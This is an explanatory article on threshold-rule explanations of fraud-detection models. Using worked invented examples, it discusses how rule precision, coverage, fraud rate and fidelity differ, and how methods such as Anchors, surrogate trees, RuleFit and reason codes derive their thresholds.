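# Rule-based explanations of fraud-detection models: what they can and cannot justify to analysts and regulators

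## Fraud scores, aggregated behaviour and the claims a rule can support

A rule-based explanation of a fraud-detection model is a short set of conditions, such as "five or more payments in an hour from a new device", offered as the reason the model gave a payment a high score. Banks, card processors and online merchants run these models on each payment to estimate how likely it is to be fraudulent, usually in well under a second. The models combine dozens or hundreds of inputs in ways that nobody can follow by reading them. Yet analysts need reasons for the results when they decide whether to release a payment, as do the colleagues who test the model, the public authorities that supervise the bank, and customers whose cards are declined. Threshold rules are attractive explanations because almost anyone can read them. What a rule justifies depends on how people use it. It can describe the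 model accurately and still be a poor guide to fraud, or to what the customer could have done differently.

### From payment record to decision

A bank receives each card payment as a record with only a few fields. *Baseline feature transformation*, a chapter of the online textbook Fraud Detection Handbook, uses simulated data in which each row has an identifier, a date and time, an amount, a customer number, a number for the merchant's terminal and a label that marks the payment as legitimate or fraudulent. One row records that customer 0 spent 54.72 at terminal 6569 at 08:51 on 2 April 2018. A statistical model can do little with these fields as they stand, because an amount of 54.72 can be ordinary on one card and unusual on another, and the customer and terminal numbers are only labels whose size has no meaning.

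The bank therefore adds aggregated features, which are model inputs that summarise a card's past behaviour over a time window. The Fraud Detection Handbook computes some of the simplest, the number of payments and the average amount over one, seven and thirty days. For the 08:51 payment, the one-day count is 3 and the average is 59.52, while the seven-day count is 4 and the average is 75.54. They differ because a payment of 123.59 at 07:19 the previous morning has just dropped out of the one-day window. The card's spending over the day is 178.57, and the new payment is about 0.72 times the seven-day average. A one-hour count would be 1, because the previous payment was at 19:02 the evening before and the Handbook's code includes the current payment in its own window. Anyone reading a rule about "five payments in an hour" therefore needs to know that the fifth is the payment awaiting a decision.

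According to the survey *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020), frauds tend to come in bursts of several payments close together, so short time windows suit fraud detection. Most feature design for card fraud follows the kind of aggregation that Whitrow, Hand and Juszczak (2009) described in *Transaction aggregation as a strategy for credit card fraud detection*. Later features also compare recent activity with the card's own history. *On the Potential of Network-Based Features for Fraud Detection* (2024), which draws on data from the Dutch bank ING, includes a feature that compares a customer's average payment over the past seven days with the average over a longer period. In *Explainability Solution Space*, Mestre, Albert and colleagues (2026) describe a representative but hypothetical European system with 87 inputs. These include payment counts and total spending over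 an hour, a day and a week, relative to each cardholder's baseline, as well as location and device checks.

Some features describe the terminal's history instead of the card's. For each terminal, the Fraud Detection Handbook computes the share of payments in recent time windows that were fraudulent. It shifts these windows back by a week because a bank learns of a fraud only after a complaint or an investigation.

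The model turns all this into a fraud score, a number for how likely the payment is to be fraudulent. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the live pipeline at the payments company Ant International. One service gathers the features and the past payments of the user, card and device, and another computes the score. A "strategy platform" then combines the score with the active rules and a limit on how many payments the company may interrupt. Fetching the past payments takes 50 to 60 milliseconds, and the whole sequence has to finish within 250.

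*ARMS* (Aparício, Barata and colleagues, 2020) describes systems at the fraud-detection company Feedzai that accept a payment, decline it, or raise an alert so that a human analyst can decide. In a simple arrangement, alerts are raised for payments whose scores fall in a middle range, called the review band. Payments that score below the band go through, and the bank declines those that score above it. But the score does not always determine the action. Several rules may fire on one payment, and the rule with the highest priority determines the action, so a payment from a blacklisted card can be declined even when its score is low. In that case, an explanation of the score would not explain why the payment was declined.

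Some models no longer rely only on hand-made aggregates. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) presents a model for the digital bank Revolut that works directly from raw sequences of events, and the Ant International model uses raw histories together with engineered features. A rule about hourly counts can still describe how such a model behaves, but the model may never compute those counts.

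### The rarity of fraud

Nearly all payments are legitimate. According to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, about 17.06 million of the about 111.05 billion payments made in 2024 with cards issued in the European Economic Area were fraudulent, or 0.015%. The rate was 0.068% for remote payments, such as online purchases, and 0.003% for payments in person.

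Suppose, as an invented example, that a bank handles 1,000,000 payments, of which 2,000 are fraudulent, and its model flags 5,000 because their scores are high enough for review or decline. The fraud rate of 0.2% is about three times the European rate for remote card payments, while the flagged share of 0.5% matches the intervention limit at Ant International. A model that approved everything would classify 998,000 payments correctly, or 99.8% of them, but would catch no fraud. A perfect model that had to flag 5,000 payments would still flag 3,000 honest ones, because only 2,000 are fraudulent.

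Accuracy is therefore a bad target, and developers choose others. Visbeek, Acar and den Hengst (2023), in *Explainable Fraud Detection with Deep Symbolic Classification*, train their model to maximise the F1 score, 2pr/(p + r), where p is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent and r is the share of frauds that the model flags. Honest payments that pass without a flag do not enter the formula, so approving them adds nothing to the score.

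The cut-off for a flag often depends on how many payments the bank can interrupt. The system in *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) sets its threshold to meet a limit on false alarms and re-estimates the threshold from recent scores as traffic changes. The same score can therefore trigger a flag one month but not the next, so a rule that describes which payments the model flags holds only for the period in which it was measured.

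Even strong models leave a lot of fraud outside the flagged group. Han and colleagues found that at Ant International, the 0.5% of payments the older model scored as riskiest contained 7.39% of the transactions that later proved bad. The new model raised that share to 29.79%, a large improvement, but about seven in ten bad transactions still fell outside the top 0.5%. Investigators can also check only a few alerts a day, according to the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system*, and may start ignoring alerts when too many turn out to be false.

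### Rules that act and rules that describe

Banks used threshold rules on payments long before anyone needed them to explain a model, and many banks still use them. An operating rule directly triggers an action. The Fraud Detection Handbook's example is a rule that denies any internet payment on an unsecured website. Investigators write such rules by hand from experience, and the rules become less effective as fraudsters change their habits. When Aparício and colleagues pruned the rule systems of two real clients, they could keep the original performance with about half of the rules in one case and about a fifth in the other. A bank's use of a rule is therefore weak evidence that the rule improves the system's performance.

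An explanatory rule is one that a person writes, or a program generates, to describe why a model gave a certain score. It triggers no action, but it can have the same wording as an operating rule, so the two get confused. The conditions of an operating rule are the actual reason it declines a payment, whereas an explanatory rule comes after the model has flagged a payment and may be incomplete or wrong about what the model responded to. It is usually a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method computes after the model is trained. Some methods search for a rule around a single payment, and others extract rules from a surrogate model, a simpler model trained to imitate the complex one.

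Feature attributions and counterfactual explanations are two alternatives to rules. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, describes both for financial regulators. A feature attribution gives each input a number for how much it raised or lowered the score. Two common methods are SHAP, which divides the score among the inputs, and LIME, which fits a simple model to slightly altered copies of the case. A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the inputs that would have changed the output.

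In an invented example, a payment is the sixth in an hour on a card that has spent four times its daily average, and it comes from a device the bank first saw two hours ago. An attribution might give +0.31 for the hourly count, +0.22 for the spending and +0.17 for the device. This shows which input weighed most but not where any boundary lies, so the reader cannot tell whether four payments would have had the same effect as six. A rule gives boundaries (five payments, three times the average) but no weights. A counterfactual might be that the payment would have passed if the device had been familiar, which is useful to know about this payment but may be false of the next. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which feature importance and SHAP were the methods British financial institutions used most. Findings about how people use attributions do not automatically hold for rules.

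### Coverage, precision, fraud rate and fidelity

The invented bank uses a rule with three conditions to explain its flagged payments: at least 5 payments in an hour, spending over 3 times the card's daily average, and a device first seen within the last 24 hours. Of the million payments, 1,000 meet all three conditions. The model flags 960 of these, and 300 of the 1,000 are fraudulent.

| Measure | Definition | Invented example |
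|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of all payments that meet the rule's conditions | 1,000 of 1,000,000, or 0.1% |
| Rule precision | Among payments that meet the conditions, the share to which the model gives the output the rule states | 960 of 1,000, or 96% |
| Fraud rate of the rule | Among payments that meet the conditions, the share that are in fact fraudulent | 300 of 1,000, or 30% |

The word "precision" causes trouble. In most writing on fraud detection it means the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, the p in the F1 formula. Rule precision measures agreement with the model instead. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, a method for explaining single predictions by rules, define it this way, along with coverage:

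prec(A) = E[1(f(z) = f(x))], with z drawn from D(z | A)

cov(A) = E[A(z)], with z drawn from D

Here f is the model, x is the case to explain, and A(z) equals 1 when a case z meets the rule's conditions and 0 otherwise. D is a distribution of altered cases, and D(z | A) is the part of it that meets the conditions. Precision is the expected share of cases in D(z | A) that get the same output as x. Neither formula includes whether a payment was fraudulent, so a rule could have a precision of 100% even if the model were wrong about every payment that meets its conditions.

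Ribeiro and colleagues require a precision of at least 0.95 in their examples. The invented rule's 96% is above that threshold, but the two figures are not strictly comparable. For tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues hold the rule's conditions fixed and draw the rest of each row from a validation set, so their cases are partly artificial, whereas the 96% is a plain count over the bank's payments. The bank can compute rule precision the same afternoon by running the model, but it has to wait for complaints and investigations before it knows the fraud rate.

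Fidelity is the broader notion of how closely an explanation or simplified model reproduces the original model's outputs. If the bank measures it as the share of all payments on which the two agree, the rarity of flagged payments badly distorts the result, because a surrogate that flagged nothing would still agree with this model on 99.5% of payments.

### Six claims

People who cite the invented rule may be using it to support any of six claims, and the evidence differs for each.

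1. *The payment meets the conditions.* Anyone with the payment's features can check this. Mistakes come from bad data or from definitions, such as whether the hour includes the current payment.
2. *The model usually flags such payments.* Rule precision is the evidence, 96% in the example. Checking it takes the model and a set of payments, and no knowledge of which were fraudulent.
3. *Such payments are often fraudulent.* This rests on the fraud rate of the rule, 30%, and on confirmed outcomes. It could be true at a bank that had no model.
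4. *Changing the conditions would change the score.* Somebody has to alter the payment and run the model again. Rule precision cannot stand in for that test, because it concerns only payments that meet the conditions, and the model in the example also flags 4,040 payments that do not.
5. *The conditions cause fraud, or reveal it.* If they reveal it, the burst of spending is a trace of something that has already gone wrong. The theft of card details, for instance, accounts for around 65% of fraudulent remote card payments in the figures of the EBA and ECB. If they cause it, then preventing the burst would prevent the fraud. The counts in the example are the same either way.
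6. *The action was justified.* Declining all 1,000 payments would stop 300 frauds and turn away 700 honest customers' payments. Whether that is acceptable depends on the sums at stake, on what else the bank could have done (a text message to the cardholder, say), and on its policies and the law.

An analyst reviewing a payment from the review band has to decide whether it is fraudulent. The rule's conditions help show what to look at, and the fraud rate bears directly on the decision. Rule precision adds very little, because the analyst already knows that the model flagged the payment. If the interface displays "96%" beside the rule without a label, the analyst may mistake it for the chance of fraud, which in the example is closer to a third of that figure.

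The model validator, who tests the model independently of the people who built it, wants by contrast to know what the model usually does with such payments and whether its scores respond sensibly to changes in the inputs. Validation is part of model risk management, which is the governance, testing and monitoring a bank uses to limit harm from wrong or misused models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues assign explanations of a model's overall behaviour mainly to developers, validators and regulators, and those of single outputs mainly to customers.

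That division does not fully fit supervisors. They care about the model as a whole, but Mestre and colleagues say that compliance officers and regulators also need to reconstruct the reasoning behind any individual blocking decision. That reasoning includes the simplest claim, that the payment met the conditions, and the hardest, that the bank was justified in acting. Mestre and colleagues rate extracted rules 5 out of 5 for auditability but 2 out of 5 for actionability, meaning how useful they are to someone who has to act. The ratings are their own judgements from the literature, and they list studies with analysts and compliance officers as future work.

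Claims about causes tend to come from the banks themselves. Visbeek and colleagues point out that banks want to detect fraud and also to reduce the opportunity for it, for example with stricter security. A bank that delays every payment from a new device because new devices appear in its explanatory rules assumes that the delay will stop frauds rather than just move them to devices it already knows.

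A customer whose payment was declined mostly wants to know what would have made it go through, and whether the bank was right to refuse it. A counterfactual answers the first question directly. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 who would have got the loan at £45,000. The invented rule seems to imply similar advice, to make fewer payments or use an older device, but nobody has yet run the model on the altered payment to see whether this would work.

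## How threshold rules are derived from a scoring model

Researchers were learning fraud rules from data well before anyone used such rules to explain a model. In the 1990s, Tom Fawcett and Foster Provost of the telephone company NYNEX worked on mobile phone cloning, in which a thief copied the identification numbers of a customer's phone into another handset and the thief's calls appeared on the customer's bill. *Adaptive Fraud Detection* (Fawcett and Provost, 1997) describes a program that took the calls of one account at a time and searched for combinations of conditions that separated the thief's calls from the customer's. In their example, a call made at night from the Bronx is likely to be fraudulent, with a certainty of 0.89. That figure estimates the share of such calls on that one account that are fraudulent, not how often the rule agrees with a model.

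Treating accounts separately preserved patterns that pooled data would hide. Suppose half the customers live in New York and half in Los Angeles, and thieves use the New Yorkers' numbers in Los Angeles and the Angelenos' numbers in New York. The city where a call is made is then no help in detecting fraud across all calls, but it is a very good indicator on any single account.

The search produced 3,630 rules that each applied to at least two accounts, and a selection step cut them to 99. No single cut-off for these rules suited every customer, since a night-time call from the Bronx is ordinary for someone who lives there. The program therefore measured each customer's behaviour over thirty days without fraud. For some checks, it stored the largest number of matching calls in a day, and any later day with more counted as suspicious. For others, it stored the mean and standard deviation of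 the minutes used. If a customer averaged five minutes a night from the Bronx, with a standard deviation of two, a day with fifteen minutes would get a value of (15 − 5)/2 = 5. The final detector combined eleven such checks in a weighted sum.

One of the strongest rules, that a cell site of 0 indicated fraud, turned out to be worthless. After talking to the people who supplied the database, Fawcett and Provost concluded that the refund process sometimes erased or replaced the cell site. Calls were labeled fraudulent because they had been refunded, so the rule reflected the company's record-keeping rather than thieves' behavior. The researchers found five or six misleading values of this kind and removed the records that contained them.

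In that system, rules fed the detector, whereas neural networks for card fraud produced the score first and the reasons afterwards. In *Fraud detection using predictive modeling*, an HNC Software patent, Gopinathan, Biafore and colleagues criticise detection by simple threshold conditions because cut-offs on single variables miss the interactions between them. Their network scores each payment, and the analyst's screen shows the score next to explanations that come from "reason codes". HNC later merged with Fair Isaac, now FICO. FICO's *Explainable AI in Fraud Detection* dates the launch of its neural-network product, Falcon, to 1992 and the patent application for its reason-code method to 1996.

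Newer methods produce rules with several conditions. Some rules describe one decision and others a whole model, and their thresholds come from quite different sources.

### Anchors: a search around one payment

The Anchors method of Ribeiro and colleagues explains one model output at a time. It takes the payment, a collection of other payments to sample from, and the model, which it runs without using its internals. The user also sets a required precision, τ, and an allowed chance of error, δ. The method returns a single rule that the payment meets.

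1. Cut each numeric feature into bins and list the conditions that are true of this payment, such as "five or more payments in the past hour".
2. Start from an empty rule, which every payment meets.
3. Form candidate rules by adding each remaining condition in turn.
4. For each candidate, make altered copies of the payment. A copy satisfies the conditions in the rule and takes all its other values from one randomly drawn payment. Run the model on the copies and count how often the output stays the same.
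5. Keep the most precise candidates and go back to step 3, until a rule meets the precision requirement.

No finite sample gives the exact precision of a rule, so the requirement is statistical:

P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

The method searches for the rule A with the largest coverage, cov(A), among those whose precision is at least τ with probability at least 1 − δ. Ribeiro and colleagues set τ to 0.95 and δ to 0.05.

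In the invented example, the payment is the sixth in an hour, spending is four times the daily average, and the bank first saw the device two hours ago. The model flags it. Suppose only three conditions are available and the sampling gives these results:

| Rule | Precision on altered copies | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Empty rule | 0.5% | 100% |
| 5 or more payments in an hour | 14% | 0.8% |
| Spending over 3 times the daily average | 5% | 2% |
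| Device first seen within 24 hours | 4% | 3% |
| Payments and spending | 61% | 0.2% |
| Payments and device | 72% | 0.15% |
| All three conditions | 97% | 0.1% |

The hourly count is the first condition selected, although a rule with only that condition would be wrong about most copies. Adding the device condition raises precision to 72%, and adding the spending condition raises it to 97%. The rule covers 8,000 of the million payments with one condition, 1,500 with two, and 1,000 with all three.

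The algorithm keeps sampling until it can tell whether a rule's true precision meets the required 95%. If the model flags 194 of the first 200 copies, the estimated precision is 97%, but a standard lower bound on the true precision (a Chernoff bound at 95% confidence) is only about 93%. At the same rate of agreement, the bound passes 95% after a little over 600 copies. In each round, the algorithm concentrates its samples on the candidate rules that are hardest to tell apart, to run the model as few times as possible.

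Adding only the best condition in each round is risky because a poor early choice cannot be undone. The published algorithm therefore keeps ten candidate rules from round to round (beam search) and returns the one that covers the most cases while meeting the precision requirement. To save time, it also accepts candidates whose precision may be up to 0.1 below that of the best ones. As a result, two runs on the same payment and model can return different rules.

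The bank fixed the "five" in this rule before the search began, when it cut the hourly counts into bins. If the top bin had started at four, the search could have returned "four or more" but never "five or more". The wider bin could also have lengthened the rule, because if the model passes many payments with a count of four, precision falls and the search has to add another condition. The Alan Turing Institute lists this as a limitation of Anchors, warning that the bins can "create arbitrary thresholds".

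The rule depends on the altered copies as much as on the bins. A copy might combine six payments in the past hour with a one-day count of two, taken from another customer's payment. No real card can have that history, yet the model's response to it counts towards the rule's precision. Crupi, Regoli and colleagues (2024) object in *DTOR* that this sampling completely breaks the correlations between the features in the rule and the rest. Drawing the copies differently could change a rule's precision, and so when the search stops.

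Anchors works less well for some payments. When the model passes a payment, the empty rule already has a precision of 99.5%, because the model passes nearly everything, so the search can stop without adding any conditions. The rule tends to be long for a payment close to the cut-off. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts high income with a probability of only 0.57, and the rule needs nine of the person's twelve features. They expect very rare classes to need long rules too. Flagged payments are rare, and those at the low end of the review band are also close to the cut-off, so analysts see many of the payments for which short rules are hardest to find.

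Ribeiro and colleagues needed between a few seconds and a few minutes per explanation. That is far too slow while a payment is being processed, but it may be fast enough for an alert waiting in a queue. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *MAnchors*, note that sampling takes most of the time, and they speed up the search by storing partly built rules. When a similar case arrives, their program swaps the new case's features into a stored rule and continues from there instead of starting with an empty rule. The explanation of a payment can therefore depend on which payments the program explained earlier.

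Each anchor describes only one decision. To describe more of the model's behaviour, Ribeiro and colleagues select a small set of anchors that together cover as many cases as possible. Two anchors with opposite predictions can still apply to the same case. They think this is unlikely, and suggest alerting the user and investigating further when it happens.

### Paths through decision trees

A decision tree sorts payments by asking threshold questions, such as whether the hourly count is above 4.5. Each payment ends in a group called a leaf, and the answers that led there form a rule. If the bank's model were one small tree, its paths would be exact explanations. For any other model, someone has to train a tree to imitate it.

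Crupi and colleagues, who work at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, fit a new decision tree for each record they explain. Their method is meant for internal auditors, who review records that an anomaly detector has ranked as unusual and who may know little about data analysis. The tree is trained to predict the anomaly scores of the training records and the record being explained, with a very large weight on the latter. The path that this record follows through the tree becomes the rule, so the record always satisfies it. Unlike Anchors, which needs a yes-or-no output, this method works with the score itself.

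The weight is a tenth of the number of training records. With a million payments, one payment would count as much as 100,000 others, which makes the tree reproduce its score closely. The same weight can make the leaf misleading. Suppose the payment scores 0.90 and shares its leaf with 1,000 others that average 0.40. The tree's prediction for the leaf is

(100,000 × 0.90 + 1,000 × 0.40) / 101,000 ≈ 0.895

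so it looks as if payments of this kind score about 0.90, when most of them score less than half that. Crupi and colleagues measure the precision of the rule separately, and a bank that copied the method would have to do the same. For this they start with real records that meet the whole rule, then add records that fail only one condition and adjust the value that fails, and so on. This keeps more of the natural correlations than the Anchors copies do.

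The thresholds come from the surrogate tree, which places each split where it best separates high scores from low ones in the training records. Crupi and colleagues allow up to eight splits per path, and on their bank's data the rules averaged between six and eight conditions, depending on the detector. A lower limit would give shorter rules that fit the scores less closely.

Their examples include comparisons with Anchors on the same detector and the same records from a medical dataset. For one record, Anchors gives "feature 9 above 1 and feature 7 above 1", while the tree gives "feature 9 above 2 and feature 7 above 1.5". For another, the two rules share no features, with Anchors using features 8 and 7 and the tree using features 0 and 12. Both rules may describe the detector well enough, since different conditions can be sufficient for the same output, but neither can be the only reason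 for the score. The detector in these examples measures how unusual a record is, not how likely it is to be fraudulent, but the procedure needs only scores, so it could run on a fraud score without changes.

A tree can also supply rules for all payments at once. Martins, Bravo and colleagues (2024), in *RIFF*, work at Feedzai and the University of Porto, and they want short lists of operating rules that rarely hit honest customers. They train trees on payments labelled as fraudulent or honest and turn every leaf into a candidate rule. From these candidates they want the set S that solves

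maximise TPR(S), subject to FPR(S) ≤ FPR_max

where TPR is the share of frauds that the rules catch and FPR is the share of honest payments that they hit. Finding the best set is computationally infeasible for large numbers of candidates, so the program builds one greedily. It takes the rule with the highest fraud rate, sets aside the payments that this rule covers, recalculates the fraud rates of the others on what is left, and repeats until the limit is used up.

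At the invented bank, with 2,000 frauds and 998,000 honest payments, a limit of 0.1% allows the rules to hit 998 honest payments. Suppose the trees offer three candidates, and the counts leave out payments that a rule higher in the table already covers:

| Candidate rule | Frauds | Honest payments | Fraud rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny payment followed within minutes by a large one | 200 | 100 | 67% |
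| Five payments, triple spending, new device | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Night-time payment at a terminal with recent fraud | 150 | 450 | 25% |

The program selects the tiny-payment rule and the new-device rule, which together catch 500 of the 2,000 frauds and flag 800 honest payments. Adding the night-time rule would catch another 150 frauds but raise the number of honest payments flagged to 1,250, which is over the bank's limit. With a limit of 0.15%, the program would have included it. The rule's absence therefore reflects the bank's tolerance for false alarms and does not mean that the pattern is harmless.

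Martins and colleagues call the share in the last column "precision", though it is not rule precision. The calculation uses no fraud score, so these rules describe fraud in the data and do not explain a model. A bank could use the same procedure to explain a model by replacing the fraud labels with the model's flags. The selected rules would then describe the model as a whole, and the limit would apply to payments that the rules flag and the model does not.

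Resampling can also inflate a rule's apparent fraud rate. Because frauds are scarce, Martins and colleagues build and select their rules on samples in which 30% of cases are positive. If the invented bank did this, the new-device rule, with a true fraud rate of 30%, would have a fraud rate of about 99% in the sample. Ranking the rules by fraud rate would give the same order, since resampling raises all their rates together, but the percentages would be useless to an analyst unless somebody converted them back to true rates.

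Thresholds can also come from experts. In *Reducing false positives in bank anti-fraud systems based on rule induction*, Vorobyev and Krivitskaya (2022) split a bank's expert-written rules into pieces and use the pieces as inputs to tree models trained on more than 20 million card records. The trees recombine the pieces into new operating rules, mainly to recognise honest payments that the bank was blocking by mistake. A cut-off in such a rule can be one that an expert picked years earlier, and the data are evidence only that it is useful in combination with others.

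### Compact rule sets from many trees

Many fraud models are ensembles, which add up or average the outputs of hundreds of trees. Every path from root to leaf is a rule, so a list of all the rules would describe the model exactly, but it would be too long for anyone to read. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko, 2025) gives the example of 500 trees with up to six splits per path. Each tree has up to 2⁶ = 64 leaves, so the ensemble has up to 500 × 64 = 32,000 rules.

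RuleFit, which Friedman and Popescu published in 2008, is an early way to thin them out. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the method collects the rules from all the trees and uses a statistical technique called the lasso to keep a small selection. Let r_k(x) be 1 if payment x meets rule k and 0 otherwise. In its simplest form, the method chooses weights w that minimise

Σ_i (y_i − w_0 − Σ_k w_k r_k(x_i))² + λ Σ_k |w_k|

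The first part is the prediction error on the outcomes y, and the second is a penalty on the size of the weights. The penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero, which removes the corresponding rules. A larger λ leaves fewer rules.

Each surviving rule is harder to interpret alone because a payment's prediction is the sum of the weights of all the rules it meets. A rule with a positive weight may be there mainly to correct another rule whose negative weight is too large. The lasso also tends to keep one of several near-duplicate rules. If some trees split the hourly count at 4.5 and others at 5.5, the final set may contain "above 4.5" only because it fit the training data slightly better.

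RuleFit does not limit the length of its rules, so deep trees yield long ones. Liu and colleagues' method can end a rule partway along its path through the tree, which lets it limit the number of rules and their length together. The user sets the limit and chooses what counts toward it. If each rule counts as one unit, the method can select a few long rules. Counting each condition instead favors shorter rules. In an example on household income, ten rules predicted almost as well as the full 500 trees, though that is weak evidence of how the method would perform on a task where one case in 500 is positive.

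With a tree ensemble, the thresholds come from the model's own splits. But "above 4.5" is only one of many points where the score changes slightly, and the final rule set leaves out the others. A neural network has no such splits, so a bank would first have to train a tree ensemble to imitate it, and the thresholds would come from the imitation. The result also depends on y, the target used to fit the weights. Liu and colleagues fit theirs to the actual outcomes, which produces a new, smaller predictor built from parts of the old one. To describe the bank's model instead, the weights would have to be fit to its fraud scores.

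*RCProb* (Obregon, 2026) merges the rules instead. It turns every path into a rule and works through the trees one by one, combining each rule in the current set with each rule from the next tree. For example, a rule about the hourly count and one about the age of the device become a single rule with both conditions. The method discards combinations that cover too few cases or predict too poorly, removes conditions that do not help, and keeps the new set if it is better than the previous one. The result is an ordered list that describes the whole model, with a default outcome for cases that meet no rule. A payment is explained by the first rule it meets, so the fourth rule applies only to payments that have failed the first three, and a screen that shows the fourth rule alone leaves out that condition.

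Each rule also carries a probability, and Obregon's main concern is that earlier versions made it too extreme. A rule that covers eight training payments, all fraudulent, would claim a probability of 100%. A program that searches through thousands of rules for the best percentages will find many such flukes. RCProb corrects the figure in two steps. It first adds up to five imaginary cases whose fraud rate comes from the original ensemble. If the ensemble gives 60% for that region, the estimate becomes

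(8 + 5 × 0.60) / (8 + 5) ≈ 0.85

The method then combines this first estimate, here 85%, with a second one that treats the rule's conditions as separate pieces of evidence for fraud. For a rule with N cases, the second estimate gets the weight N/(N + 50), which is 8/58, or about 14%, for a rule with 8 cases. If the second estimate is 70%, the final probability is 0.14 × 0.70 + 0.86 × 0.85, or roughly 83%. This is an estimate of the rule's fraud rate, not of its precision.

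The cut-offs for discarding rules could determine whether any fraud rules survive. Obregon tries settings that include a minimum precision of 50%, measured against the true outcomes, and a minimum coverage of 1%. With those limits, a rule at the invented bank would have to cover at least 10,000 payments, at least 5,000 of them fraudulent. No fraud rule could pass, because there are only 2,000 frauds in total. The new-device rule, with its fraud rate of 30%, would fail the precision test even without a coverage limit. A bank could lower the limits or train on a sample with extra frauds, but Obregon's tests do not show how well that would work here, because the most lopsided of the 23 datasets has about 28 common cases for each rare one, compared with 499 at the invented bank.

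### Reason codes and borrowed thresholds

Reason codes give an analyst a few stock phrases instead of a rule. In a simple version, software computes a feature attribution, takes the largest contributions and looks up a phrase for each. For the invented payment, the analyst might read "many recent payments", "unusual spending" and "new device". These phrases contain no numbers, and if the person writing them changes the first to "five or more payments in an hour", that person has chosen the threshold of five without deriving it from the attribution.

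The method in FICO's 1996 application works differently. Hari Titan, the inventor, wanted to avoid an existing technique that replaces each input in turn with its average value and scores the payment again. With 100 inputs, that takes 100 extra scores per payment, which was too slow for a busy card system. Titan, in *Fast explanations of scored observations*, prepares a table in advance instead. The program sorts a large set of past payments by one input, cuts the sorted list into as many as 20 bins of roughly equal size, and stores the average fraud score in each bin. It does the same for every other input. A designer then writes a phrase for each bin that needs one. When a new payment arrives, the program finds its bin for every input and picks the input j for which

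|s − E_j|

is smallest, where s is the payment's score and E_j is the average score in its bin. The inputs with the next smallest gaps supply the secondary reasons.

Suppose the invented payment scores 0.91, and the average scores in its bins are 0.40 for the hourly count, 0.25 for the spending and 0.15 for the device. The count's average is closest to the payment's score, so the count becomes the main reason. But the order would be the same for any score above 0.40. When a payment scores higher than all its bin averages, the method ranks the inputs by those averages, each of which is based on one input alone. The combination of a burst of payments and a new device may have driven this score up, but the table has no entry for combinations. The chosen phrase therefore describes an association in past scores and may not match the largest attribution for this payment.

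In Titan's example, the input SIC_RISK measures how risky the type of shop is. Values above 5.12 fall into the top bin, whose phrase describes a "high risk type store". The program got 5.12 by sorting past payments and counting down from the top, so this threshold depends on those payments and on how many bins the designer asked for. It need not appear anywhere in the network. The bin just below 5.12 has the same phrase, so the wording does not change at that point.

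In a hypothetical model, a payment's fraud score is 0.35 with three payments in the past hour, 0.43 with four, 0.52 with five and 0.60 with six, so it rises steadily with no jump at five. If the designer asks for 20 bins and the top 5% of past payments have a count of five or more, the explanation may be worded "five or more payments in an hour". With ten bins, the top 10% might start at four, and the explanation for the same payment and score would be "four or more". A customer who read the first version could reasonably think that four payments would have been fine, although four would only have lowered the score from 0.52 to 0.43.

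Different methods of choosing the reasons also give different reasons. FICO compared its method with LIME on a sample of high-scoring fraud cases, and the top three reasons were identical in only 11% of them. In 53%, two of the three matched. In one case, LIME's reasons included the rate of declined PINs for a card that had no declined PINs. FICO takes this as evidence for its own method, but it sells that method, and its own experts judged the cases. Whichever method is better, an analyst who sees only one list cannot know that another method would have produced a different one. *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability* (2021) also reports that explanation methods give different results in consumer credit. The methods it examines include SHAP and "points below maximum", a traditional method that looks for the inputs that lower an applicant's score the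 most compared with the best possible value.

FICO's *Making Interpretable Neural Networks More Explainable* (2025) describes a new training method to try to tie the phrases more closely to the network. It attaches readable reasons to each hidden feature, an intermediate quantity that the network computes from its inputs. Such a phrase would refer to something the model calculates, and to a combination of inputs where the network uses one. If the phrase included a number such as "five or more", someone would still have to run the model at four and at five to see whether the output changes.

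## What precision and fidelity figures establish

Readers usually see a rule with only one percentage. The hypothetical bank can compute at least four for its three-condition rule from the same counts, and they range from 15% to 96%. Of the million payments, 2,000 are fraudulent, and the model flags 5,000.

| Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the model flag a payment that meets the conditions? | 960 / 1,000 | 96% |
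| How often is such a payment fraudulent? | 300 / 1,000 | 30% |
| What share of the model's flags meet the conditions? | 960 / 5,000 | 19.2% |
| What share of all fraud meets the conditions? | 300 / 2,000 | 15% |

The 96% does not determine the other three figures. If the model flagged only these 960 payments, the rule would cover all of its flags. Here it leaves 4,040 flags unexplained, so a bank that presented the rule as "how our model finds fraud" would be describing less than a fifth of the model's flags.

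The counts also don't determine how many of the flagged payments that meet the rule are fraudulent. The model passes 40 of the 1,000 payments, and anywhere from none to all of those 40 could be fraudulent, so between 260 and 300 of the 960 flagged payments are frauds, or 27% to 31%. An analyst reviewing a flagged payment needs to know whether this rate is higher than the rate for all flagged payments. If 1,500 of all 5,000 flagged payments were fraudulent, the overall rate would be 30%, and knowing that a payment met the rule would hardly change the estimated chance of fraud.

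High precision is easy to get. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a rule matching every detail of a case always qualifies as an anchor, though it covers almost no other cases. Precision therefore needs a second figure. For flagged payments, the 19.2% is more useful than coverage, because the model flags only 0.5% of payments and a coverage of 0.1% looks misleadingly small.

### Agreement with a model that rarely flags

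Suppose the bank uses the rule as a surrogate model that flags the payments it covers and passes the rest. It disagrees with the real model on the 40 payments that only the rule flags and the 4,040 that only the model flags. Its fidelity, measured as agreement on all payments, is

(1,000,000 − 40 − 4,040) / 1,000,000 = 99.592%

That is less than a tenth of a percentage point above the 99.5% for a surrogate that never flags anything.

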